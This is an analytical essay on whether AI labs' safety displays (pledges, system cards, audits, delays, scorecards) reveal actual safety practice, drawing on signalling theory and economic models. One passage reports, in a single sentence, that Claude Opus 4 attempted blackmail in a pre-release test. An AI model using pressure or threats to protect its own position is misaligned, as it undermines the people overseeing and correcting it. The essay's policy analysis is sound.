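Receivers would be wrong to trust a safety signal just because it is expensive for a lab. Biologists made a similar mistake about animal signals. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden. Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in 1990, and many readers concluded that honest signals have to be wasteful. But signals in Grafen's model are honest because the same increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

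In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) calculated which signal costs are compatible with honesty across a broad class of signalling games. For honest senders, producing the signal could have a high cost, no cost, or even a net benefit. Honesty required a dishonest sender to lose more by sending the signal than it would gain from being believed.

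In the example with two labs, subtracting 4 from both costs means the report costs the careful lab nothing and the careless lab 3. With a reward of 2, only the careful lab gains from issuing the report, so the report distinguishes the two perfectly at no cost to the careful lab. A safety advertising campaign that costs every lab 100 doesn't help distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

Experimental evidence is consistent with this. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had people play a laboratory signalling game. Changing the difference in trade-offs between high-quality and low-quality senders affected honesty much more than changing what honest senders paid. In a simulation of bacteria, *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, cooperators resemble a lab with finished test results, because they produce a basic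 signal as a by-product of cooperating, while liars have to spend resources to make it. Liars appeared only where signalling and responding both took very few resources, and even there they were extremely rare.

A safety signal is informative when AI labs can send it more easily if they have already done the safety work, have less to hide, and have less to fear from a check. These advantages are distinct from wealth. A rich, careless lab may find it easier to pay for an elaborate report than a poor, careful one does, and the simple model with two kinds of lab doesn't account for this.

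### Labs that are good at looking careful

*Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, models senders who differ in both quality and gaming ability, meaning how easily they can push their display above its natural level. An AI lab's gaming ability might consist of good writers, a large policy team, and people who know which benchmarks officials read.

A simple version of their model gives

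display = q + s × b × g

Here q is the lab's care, which is also what it would display if nobody rewarded display. The stakes are s, the lab's gaming ability is g, and b is the weight readers put on the display when they judge care. A lab inflates its display more when the stakes are higher, readers give the display more weight, or the lab is better at gaming.

Suppose care and gaming ability are unrelated across labs and each has a variance of 1. The variance of displays is then 1 + s²b², of which care contributes 1. Sensible readers set b equal to care's share of the variance, so b + s²b³ = 1. When the stakes, s, are 0, b is 1 and displays reveal care perfectly. When s is 2, b is one half. When s is 10, b is one fifth, and the other four fifths of the variance in displays comes from gaming ability.

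In this model, the signal gradually becomes less informative as the reward grows, whereas in the example with costs of 4 and 7 it fails suddenly at a particular reward. Readers aren't fooled on average, because they discount every lab's display by the right amount. But the comparison between labs is unfair, because a careful lab with a small communications staff looks worse than a middling one with a large staff.

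Frankel and Kartik also found that when a new group starts to reward a display, the stakes rise and the people who were already using it learn less about quality. Credit scores were one of their applications. By the same reasoning, if officials began giving contracts to labs with impressive safety reports, the reports might become less useful to job applicants. They would become more useful to an investor who values skill at managing officials and the press, because a display is more informative about that skill when the stakes are high.

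Making a safety signal easier to fake has the same effect as raising the stakes. If new tools take 3 off both costs in the two-lab example, the careful lab's cost falls to 1 and the careless lab's to 4, so a reward of 5 is enough to make both publish. AI is such a tool. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes a study of what happens when language models write the text that workers once had to write themselves. Employers lost a reliable indication of ability, and the market moved to an equilibrium that favours low-ability workers over high-ability ones. *Undermining Mental Proof* explains more generally how the actions people use to prove their intentions become less convincing when output is easy to produce. AI labs have unusually good access to models that can write long, expert documents such as safety reports. Specific results that readers can reproduce should remain more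 informative than prose.

### When the unseen work loses out

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming misleads readers but doesn't change quality. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a different harm, in which rewarding the visible task makes the hidden one worse. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Their best-known example is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores.

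A lab might divide twelve safety researchers between public reports and unpublished testing in proportion to how much it values each. If it values them equally, six people do each. If outside rewards triple the value of reports, nine people work on reports and three on testing. The reports may be excellent, but if many labs respond this way, the labs that display more safety can, on average, be the ones that practice less of it.

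Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists. That remedy is hard to apply to AI labs because no single employer sets their rewards. An investor who ignores safety reports can't stop other investors, customers and officials from rewarding labs for them. Their suggestion to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to separate people is more practical, because a bonus for one task then doesn't tempt anybody away from the other. A lab could give its testing team a budget that its communications staff can't touch, though outsiders would have to find out whether the lab had kept to this.

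If a convincing safety report requires months of real testing, rewarding the report also rewards the testing. So receivers do better by rewarding the parts of a report that are hardest to write without doing the tests.

### Applying signalling theory to AI developers

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) sets out a framework for judging such displays. It counts any observable output as a possible signal, including what a company does without meaning to communicate anything. Under this framework, a mismatch between a lab's statements and its conduct does not automatically imply bad faith, because a policy can honestly express what its writers intend and still be useless for predicting how the company will behave.

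Fakeability is how easily a signal can be sent successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. In Rosenstock's animal examples, a gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, whereas harmless frogs copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Receivers cannot observe intentions, so they should look for signals that are harder to fake, like the leap. An added cost can also keep an easily faked signal informative, provided it isn't too high for honest senders.

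A signal also needs uptake, meaning that enough of the community uses it and reads it as intended. This makes cost a problem for the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for, because rivals can copy a cheap signal without changing what they do, while an expensive one may put the labs that send it out of business.

Finally, incentives change what a signal means, as Goodhart's law predicts. Rosenstock compares gross and gradual deception. A grocer who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg loses customers, but they still trust weight labels at other shops. Small changes to a vague unit, such as a bushel, can continue for years while buyers keep adjusting. "Extensive red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is similarly vague. A lab could halve the hours it spends on red-teaming and still use the phrase without writing anything false. It could also report the tests a model passed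 and omit related ones that it failed, a practice so common in business that people rarely call it deception.

This leads Rosenstock to doubt that extracting promises and then trying to make them credible is the best approach. Everyone wants to benefit from a promise without having to keep it. Rosenstock recommends looking for broader evidence of trustworthiness, using several kinds of evidence at once, and designing demands so that the easiest way to meet them is to behave well. The paper compares this task with that of university teachers after ChatGPT, who can police students, set work that still requires learning, or try to make students want to learn. Rosenstock thinks the second option is usually the realistic one. The paper doesn't test its framework on any lab's record, so it offers a way of thinking about AI labs more than a finding about them.

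*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, is more concrete. It discusses how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI, and sorts costly signals by how the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | By losing face or support if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models |
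| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money later | Investment in more interpretable models |

The categories come from research on how states signal to one another. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment and reducible costs to the two older kinds and tested all four in experiments. When the costs were low, only reducible costs made senders more credible.

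Under Spence's condition, none of the four kinds of signal is guaranteed to separate careful labs from careless ones. A sunk cost separates them only if careless labs find it harder to bear or benefit less from it. Tying hands fits the biologists' point best, because a lab that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty. But the penalty is real only if the promise's terms are clear enough for outsiders to recognise a breach and an audience is willing to act on one.

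CSET applied the scheme to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and testing, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but CSET judged it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch had led competitors to hurry, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. OpenAI had not intended the launch as a statement about safety, but people learned more about its commitment to safety from the launch than from the system card.

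Anthropic did better in CSET's comparison. CSET treated Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as an installment cost, paid in lost revenue, and wrote that the company had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". Any lab in that position would have lost roughly the same sales. The delay can still help distinguish careful labs from careless ones, because only a lab that cares about avoiding a race gets something it values in return. However, outsiders had only Anthropic's word for its reasons.

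Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays an account in The New Yorker, based on an unnamed source, that the paper led to a confrontation between Toner and Altman and that he then tried to have her removed. Altman regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate. The board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The paper is unusual because a director of one company was praising its rival.

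### Who could afford to fake five common displays

Almost any lab can make a safety pledge it doesn't intend to keep. The lab suffers for it only later, if keeping the pledge becomes inconvenient and people object when the lab breaks it. A lab that can rewrite its own pledge may escape with some bad publicity. When Anthropic amended its safety policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She had thought the policy misdirected from the start, because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected present harms. Her criticism did hurt the company, but probably much less than falling behind its competitors would have. A pledge with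 a date, a measurable threshold and a contractual penalty would be harder for a careless lab to fake.

Any lab with competent writers can fake the general descriptions in a safety report, but inventing results for a released model is riskier because outsiders can test the model themselves. They can't check the reasoning behind a decision to release it this way. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and argues that a report can be candid and detailed even when readers can only partly trace its conclusions to the record behind them.

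Publishing a safety report can also hurt careful labs more than careless ones. After Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test, Fortune (2025) suggested that fear of a backlash might make other companies less forthcoming. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. If readers punish labs for the failures they report, a lab that searched hard for failures loses more by publishing than one that barely looked. Any reward large enough to persuade careful labs to publish will then persuade careless labs too, so no reward can make careful labs the only ones to publish. Readers can avoid creating this problem by judging how thoroughly a lab searched and by asking more questions when a report contains no failures.

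Published research is hard to fake convincingly because producing it takes able researchers, and other scientists can try to reproduce it. It proves that the lab employs such people, but not that the engineers preparing the next model use their methods or that managers listen to them. A rich lab can afford good safety research whether or not it is careful, particularly if the research also attracts recruits or improves products. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, a publication record may therefore mostly measure resources. Academic channels add to the difficulty because, as Rosenstock points out, readers expect disinterested inquiry there, and a company's work may not deserve that trust. A paper is better evidence of practice when it reports what the lab changed in a particular model because of the research.

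A delayed release is much harder to fake as a sign of caution when a lab has a finished product, enough computing power and a rival close behind. A lab that would have waited anyway can present the wait as caution without giving anything up. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland policy centre, reports that selected technology partners got access so that defenders could prepare. In a personal blog post, *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Molyneux raised the less flattering possibility that scarcity might build demand until Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the model. Molyneux had no inside evidence for this, but the same public facts fit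 both explanations. Figures for Anthropic's spare computing capacity and forgone orders would help to tell them apart.

The length of a delay matters as well. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Toner argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed period would do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view that the pause was a positive sign, but noted that there was no assurance that labs would take enough time, and that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last. A careless lab could manage a short pause as well as a short report, because neither requires much of it.

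An outside audit can come closest to a signal that is easy for honest labs to send and hard for others. A careful lab mainly gives up staff time and accepts some risk to its secrets, while a careless lab risks having its poor practices exposed. This difference disappears if the lab picks a friendly auditor, limits what the auditor sees or decides what the public will read. A competitor is at least unlikely to be too friendly. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, partly with an automated agent that held thousands of simulated conversations with them, and found that OpenAI's o3 was often comparable to or better than Anthropic's own best public models. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate in a rival's favor, so the result is fairly believable. But the test concerned how models behaved in conversation, and a lab could agree to the same exercise while keeping its security, staffing and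 release decisions entirely hidden from the tester.

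## Models of developers facing sanctions, inspectors and customers

An outside audit deters a lab from carelessness only if the auditor is likely to catch it and the lab then loses more than it saved. Researchers have studied this problem with games in which developers face punishment, inspection or customers who can refuse to buy. Several of the games are evolutionary, meaning that players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. Only some of the games let a developer look safer than it is, which limits what we can learn from the others about safety displays.

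### Pledges that rivals can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. In each round, each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and take time, so a developer that ignores them moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. A winner that ignored precautions may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

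In their main example, carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 per round of a careful race. If the chance of disaster is 60%, and some small costs and earnings are ignored, two careful developers get 50 each per round. If one of them turns careless, it wins alone and sooner, for an expected 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60, and the other gets nothing. If both are careless, they get 30 each. Each developer therefore gains by being careless, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. With this speed advantage, the dilemma exists for disaster risks between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to be careful without outside pressure, and below it, two careless developers do better than two careful ones.

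Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to each other that they will be careful. Those that refuse can be careful or careless, and nobody punishes them. Those that pledge can keep the pledge and punish a partner that breaks it, keep it but leave the punishing to others, or break it. Developers that keep their pledges are careful only with partners that have also pledged, so a careless developer can't take advantage of them by refusing to pledge.

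Punishment slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer, but it also slows the punisher. When punishing lowers the punisher's speed by only 0.3, developers that pledge and punish take over in the lower part of the dilemma range. When it lowers the punisher's speed by 1, a careful developer has to stop altogether to punish anyone, and some cheats survive. The results are similar when an institution outside the race, such as the European Union, does the punishing. If punishment slows a cheat by only 0.5, the cheat still moves as fast as a careful developer while skipping precautions, and the scheme reduces carelessness less.

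A developer in this game can display safety without practising it, because a cheat's pledge looks the same as an honest one. The result depends on the assumption that the cheat's partner always notices the breach and can punish it in the next round, but real labs mostly can't see one another's testing. The game also has no investors or customers, so the only reason to fake a pledge is to get careful treatment from a rival. If pledges also attracted money and recruits, cheating would be more rewarding than it is here.

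### Paying inspectors who find nothing

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked who would pay to detect careless AI companies when detection is uncertain. In their model, the government requires AI companies to hire private inspectors. An inspector can spend 1 extra unit on good staff and tools, which gives it a 60% chance of catching a careless company, or save the money and catch nobody. A caught company must slow down to half the speed of a careful one. Companies are always careful, never careful, or careful only when they see that their inspector is good.

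The government can pay inspectors in two ways. A bounty rewards them only for catching careless companies. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, every inspector gets paid, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the inspector missed a careless company. With a payment of 1.2, inspectors end up with the following:

| What companies do | Bounty, good inspector | Bounty, poor inspector | Vigilant pay, good inspector | Vigilant pay, poor inspector |
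|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a good inspector | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. These companies become careful when they face a good inspector, who then finds nothing wrong and earns no bounty. Inspectors stop paying for good inspection, and the companies become careless again. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this. At 3, a good inspector earns 0.8 while companies are careless, but loses 1 once they adapt. Under vigilant pay, a good inspector keeps its 1.2 because nothing got past it, while a poor one has to give the money back. For this to work, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good inspection.

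Vigilant pay doesn't eliminate carelessness, though. If companies become careful regardless of who inspects them, a poor inspector earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Inspectors then grow lax, and careless companies can return.

The result depends on the assumptions that companies can tell how good their inspector is before they decide how careful to be, and that the government sometimes finds violations the inspector missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government therefore needs its own monitors.

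Companies in this model don't publish anything, so the closest thing to a safety display is a clean inspection record. A careless company always gets one from a poor inspector and gets one 40% of the time from a good inspector. A company's record can therefore make it look safer than it is, but the company can't do anything to widen that gap. Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation system could act as a bounty if it gave the highest ratings to inspectors that caught the most violations. Firms that test AI models might face this problem if they win clients by pointing to the failures they have exposed, because a tester whose presence made labs more careful would have fewer failures to point to.

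### When the threat of an audit makes firms say less

Penalties for misleading reports can lead companies to report less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company with two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. They expected the analysis to apply to other subjects on which companies report selectively, so the company could be a lab that runs two safety tests on a new model.

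Investors know how likely each test is to go well, but not whether the lab has the results yet. The lab can withhold a result but can't invent one, so Spence's question of who would find it worthwhile to fake a signal doesn't arise. If the lab publishes one good result and nothing else, an activist investigates. The activist sometimes finds that the lab hid a bad result, and punishes the lab for hiding it rather than for the bad result.

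The lab has a difficult choice only when it has one good result and one bad one. In this invented example, a good result adds 1 to the lab's value, a bad one adds 0, and an unpublished one adds whatever investors think it is worth on average. The lab has a 50% chance of receiving each test result before it reports. We compare a strong lab, where each test has an 80% chance of going well, with a weak lab, where the chance is 40%. The expected penalty for selective reporting (the chance of being caught times the resulting loss) is either 0 or 0.6.

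| What the lab publishes | Strong lab, no penalty | Strong lab, penalty 0.6 | Weak lab, no penalty | Weak lab, penalty 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the good result | 1.67 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both labs publish only the good result unless there is a penalty, in which case the weak lab publishes everything and the strong lab publishes nothing. Investors already expected the strong lab to do well, so it gains little from disclosing a good result and loses a lot from disclosing a bad one. They expected the weak lab to do badly, so it gains enough from its good result to offset the harm from disclosing its bad one.

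Lyon and Maxwell showed that a higher penalty can reduce selective reporting and never increases it, but can lead to either more disclosure or less. Once the expected penalty is as large as the difference in value between a good result and a bad one, a company with mixed results stays silent if its chance of success on each activity is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the company has each result in time. This threshold is about 67% when θ is 0.5 and 91% when θ is 0.9.

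Silence works because investors can't tell whether a company is hiding a result or doesn't have one. If everybody knew that a lab had run a standard set of tests, they would assume that any missing result was bad. Lyon and Maxwell therefore thought governments had reason to encourage systems that keep companies informed about their own environmental effects. But companies in the model have no reason to adopt such a system voluntarily, since it would make their claims of ignorance less believable. By the same logic, a lab could prefer that outsiders not know which tests it had run.

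Lyon and Maxwell cite better evidence for the companies that say more than for those that go silent. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters, as the model predicts for companies that outsiders expect to do badly. For the silent companies, they mention interviews in which managers worried that publicising good works would look self-serving, which isn't quite the same as hiding mixed results.

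Companies in this model choose what to say about safety but not how careful to be, so displayed safety can change while practice stays the same. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether audits make anybody safer. In *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024), companies choose both their communications and their actual emissions cuts. Under certain conditions they exaggerate their environmental record, and they put more effort into this when investors care more about the environment. Similarly, if AI investors cared more about safety, labs could put more effort into exaggerating their safety record, even if they also did more safety work.

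### Customers who pay for safety and customers who stop checking

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examined how much companies would spend on safety if no one punished them. In the study's setup, one company provides a language model, and several downstream firms build it into their products. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Then the firms negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the mistake hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

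Tsoy found that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole gains much less. For example, suppose there are five firms, their products score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the firms aim for about 50% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit.

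The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every firm but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, have as much bargaining power as the provider, and do some training of their own. If the provider also has to quadruple its data to double its usefulness to them, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. A frontier lab that sells access to its model is in the provider's position.

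In Tsoy's model, displayed safety can't differ from actual safety practice, because the firms know how much safety training the provider has done and the fees depend on what that training saves them. If the firms had to judge the provider by its system card, the provider would earn higher fees for a good system card instead. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply to toxic replies and unqualified advice but not to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

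*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models customers who have to find out which products are safe. Developers earn 0.4 from each customer who adopts their product, and making it safe costs them 0.1. Customers gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet that guesses, or pay 0.05 to follow a good outlet that is right 90% of the time.

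Only the good outlet's readers give developers a reason to be safe, because everyone else treats safe and unsafe products alike. These readers adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so being safe earns a developer an extra 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 per reader. Safety costs the developer 0.1, so it pays off only if at least 31% of users are readers. But once about 88% of products are safe, users do better if they stop paying for news and adopt every product. Unsafe products then spread until the news is worth paying for again.

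Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found cycles like this in their simulations. They also ran a version without random experimentation from more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of the runs ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to buy. When players experimented at random, the population could escape from that state. Users in this model have to pay for information that is sometimes wrong, and they stop paying when most products are safe, whereas the downstream firms in Tsoy's model know how safe the provider's model is.

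In a related model, *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and warns that AI companies can shift increasing risks onto their users. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), customers can observe a firm's or an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of a particular product, so a firm that takes few precautions can benefit from the good reputation its competitors earn through higher standards.

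In the media model, a developer's reputation differs from its practice only when the news outlet makes a random mistake. A real lab can also court journalists and choose what to show them. This would matter because if the good outlet were right less than 62.5% of the time, a developer wouldn't benefit from being safe, even if every user followed that outlet.

### How much detection and punishment would be enough

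A penalty deters a company only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If a lab saves $10 million by skipping tests and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $100 million. Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 0.6 worked best when careless companies had to slow to half speed, and that a lower rate needed a harsher penalty. They doubted that governments could bar an established company from the market, so harsher penalties can make up for weak detection only to a limited extent.

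High detection rates are also hard to sustain, because when deterrence works, inspectors paid by bounty earn nothing and readers cancel their subscriptions. Checks therefore need funding that continues even when they find no problems.

The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. A developer can avoid a penalty for breaking pledges by not making any, and a penalty for selective reporting by publishing nothing. A penalty for carelessness is harder to avoid. So punishing misleading displays will improve practice only if labs that display nothing also lose out. That happens in Han and colleagues' game, where developers are careless towards rivals that refuse to pledge. It also happens in Lyon and Maxwell's model when investors know that a company has its results. A legal duty to publish would have a similar effect.

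None of these researchers estimated their main parameters from AI companies' records. Han and colleagues say there is too little data to know in advance how risky a particular race is. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments could estimate detection rates from the reliability of current audits in related sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the evidence on the long-term effectiveness of voluntary safety measures, such as pledges, as limited.

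Different parameters can reverse the advice. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, a 50% chance of disaster falls within Han and colleagues' dilemma range, so stopping the carelessness would be worthwhile. In an illustration about language models, Bova and colleagues supposed that the risk was around 50% but that carelessness made companies about four times as fast. The dilemma range then starts at a 75% chance of disaster, and they concluded that their inspection scheme would mostly lead to over-regulation. That conclusion depends on counting only the companies' own losses from a disaster. When they added harm to outsiders, equal to 20% of the benefit to society of having the technology as early as possible, inspection looked much more worthwhile.

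## Scorecards that compare safety pledges with disclosed practice

Researchers can try to measure how closely displayed safety follows practice by scoring many AI labs on both, and several groups publish such scorecards. These rely mainly on the labs' own documents, so they measure display fairly directly, but they measure practice only where a lab, a journalist or an outside tester has documented it.

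### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what the companies had disclosed about keeping these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of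 the time, and the whole group discussed the other cases.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The average is 54% in the abstract of the published proceedings version and 53.3% in its results section. These figures replace the 52% in an earlier version by Wang and colleagues, though the difference is minor.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. If eleven companies scored zero and nobody met all three indicators, the average could be at most 21%.)

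A zero means that Wang and colleagues searched the company's public documents and found too little evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, involved publishing anything, and a security team has good reasons not to describe its defences. If one lab guards its weights closely, another barely guards them, and neither writes about it, both get a zero. A third lab that publishes a page about its access controls gets a point, although the scorers can't check whether the controls work.

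A point can also be weak evidence of safety practice. The companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, but half of them got full marks because they made no audio or image models to watermark. Meta got its point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitment was too vague to establish what would count as keeping it.

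The scorers didn't accept every claim. Salesforce cited its payments to people who report security flaws, but never said that these covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing material about its own models, but the scorers counted this as public reporting. A reader who had seen only the companies' own progress reports would have missed these gaps between what the companies claimed and what they could document.

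The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, took the top six places with an average of 74%. The other ten companies averaged about 40%. The members may be more careful, but a scorecard built from public documents can't distinguish that from being better at documentation. Members have more staff to write documents, the association publishes technical reports partly meant to help them comply, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't train large models.

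### Scores for frameworks and for transparency

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scores the promises themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

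The companies lost many marks for vagueness. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a company could decline to act without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may do more to help companies work out their own approach than to help others hold them to account.

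Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found among its peers. That is almost three times the median, and they take it as evidence that companies could do much better now. But a company could also gain many of those points by rewriting its framework, which would be the cheapest response if investors started to reward the score. They list among their study's limitations that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were.

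Some of the criteria would be harder to meet with written policies alone. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive risk officer. A company can appoint an officer without power, but someone has to hold the job, and employees and journalists can ask what that person does.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score halved, and AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024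 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95 on this index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Much of the index has little to do with safety, and companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the scorers did considerably better, so effort spent on the index raises the score. IBM's higher score therefore doesn't mean it tests its models more carefully than Anthropic, which was in a middle group that averaged 36.

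Five members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one. If so, these companies compete on transparency only enough to avoid a low rank, roughly as critics of the "race to the top" would expect.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses a wider range of evidence. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected material on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used news reports, test results and a survey as well as the companies' publications. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged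 their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticised the four leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

The reviewers saw journalism and court claims, so they could sometimes compare a policy with what happened under it, most clearly for whistleblowing. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but the reviewers lowered the company's grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies, although some of that evidence is allegations.

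In the survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. A lab that wanted only to look good would have left this detail out, because it gave critics more to work with than they had on the other labs.

The report concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence for this is limited to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where reviewers saw a gap between leaders' reassuring statements and the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A company that lobbies against a safety bill may be insincere about wanting regulation, but its lobbying is weak evidence of how thoroughly it tests its models. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025),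 also described a gap between published frameworks and actual practice, though some of their examples, such as a lack of measurable thresholds, are faults in the frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute admits it can't independently verify the companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". So a lab that exaggerated its testing in a system card could get a better grade than one that described the same testing accurately. The institute also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. It left investment in protecting model weights out of its scorecard because companies rarely disclose it.

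Others have questioned the panel's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their views could lower every grade without changing the ranking, but they could also favour labs that talk about catastrophe. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

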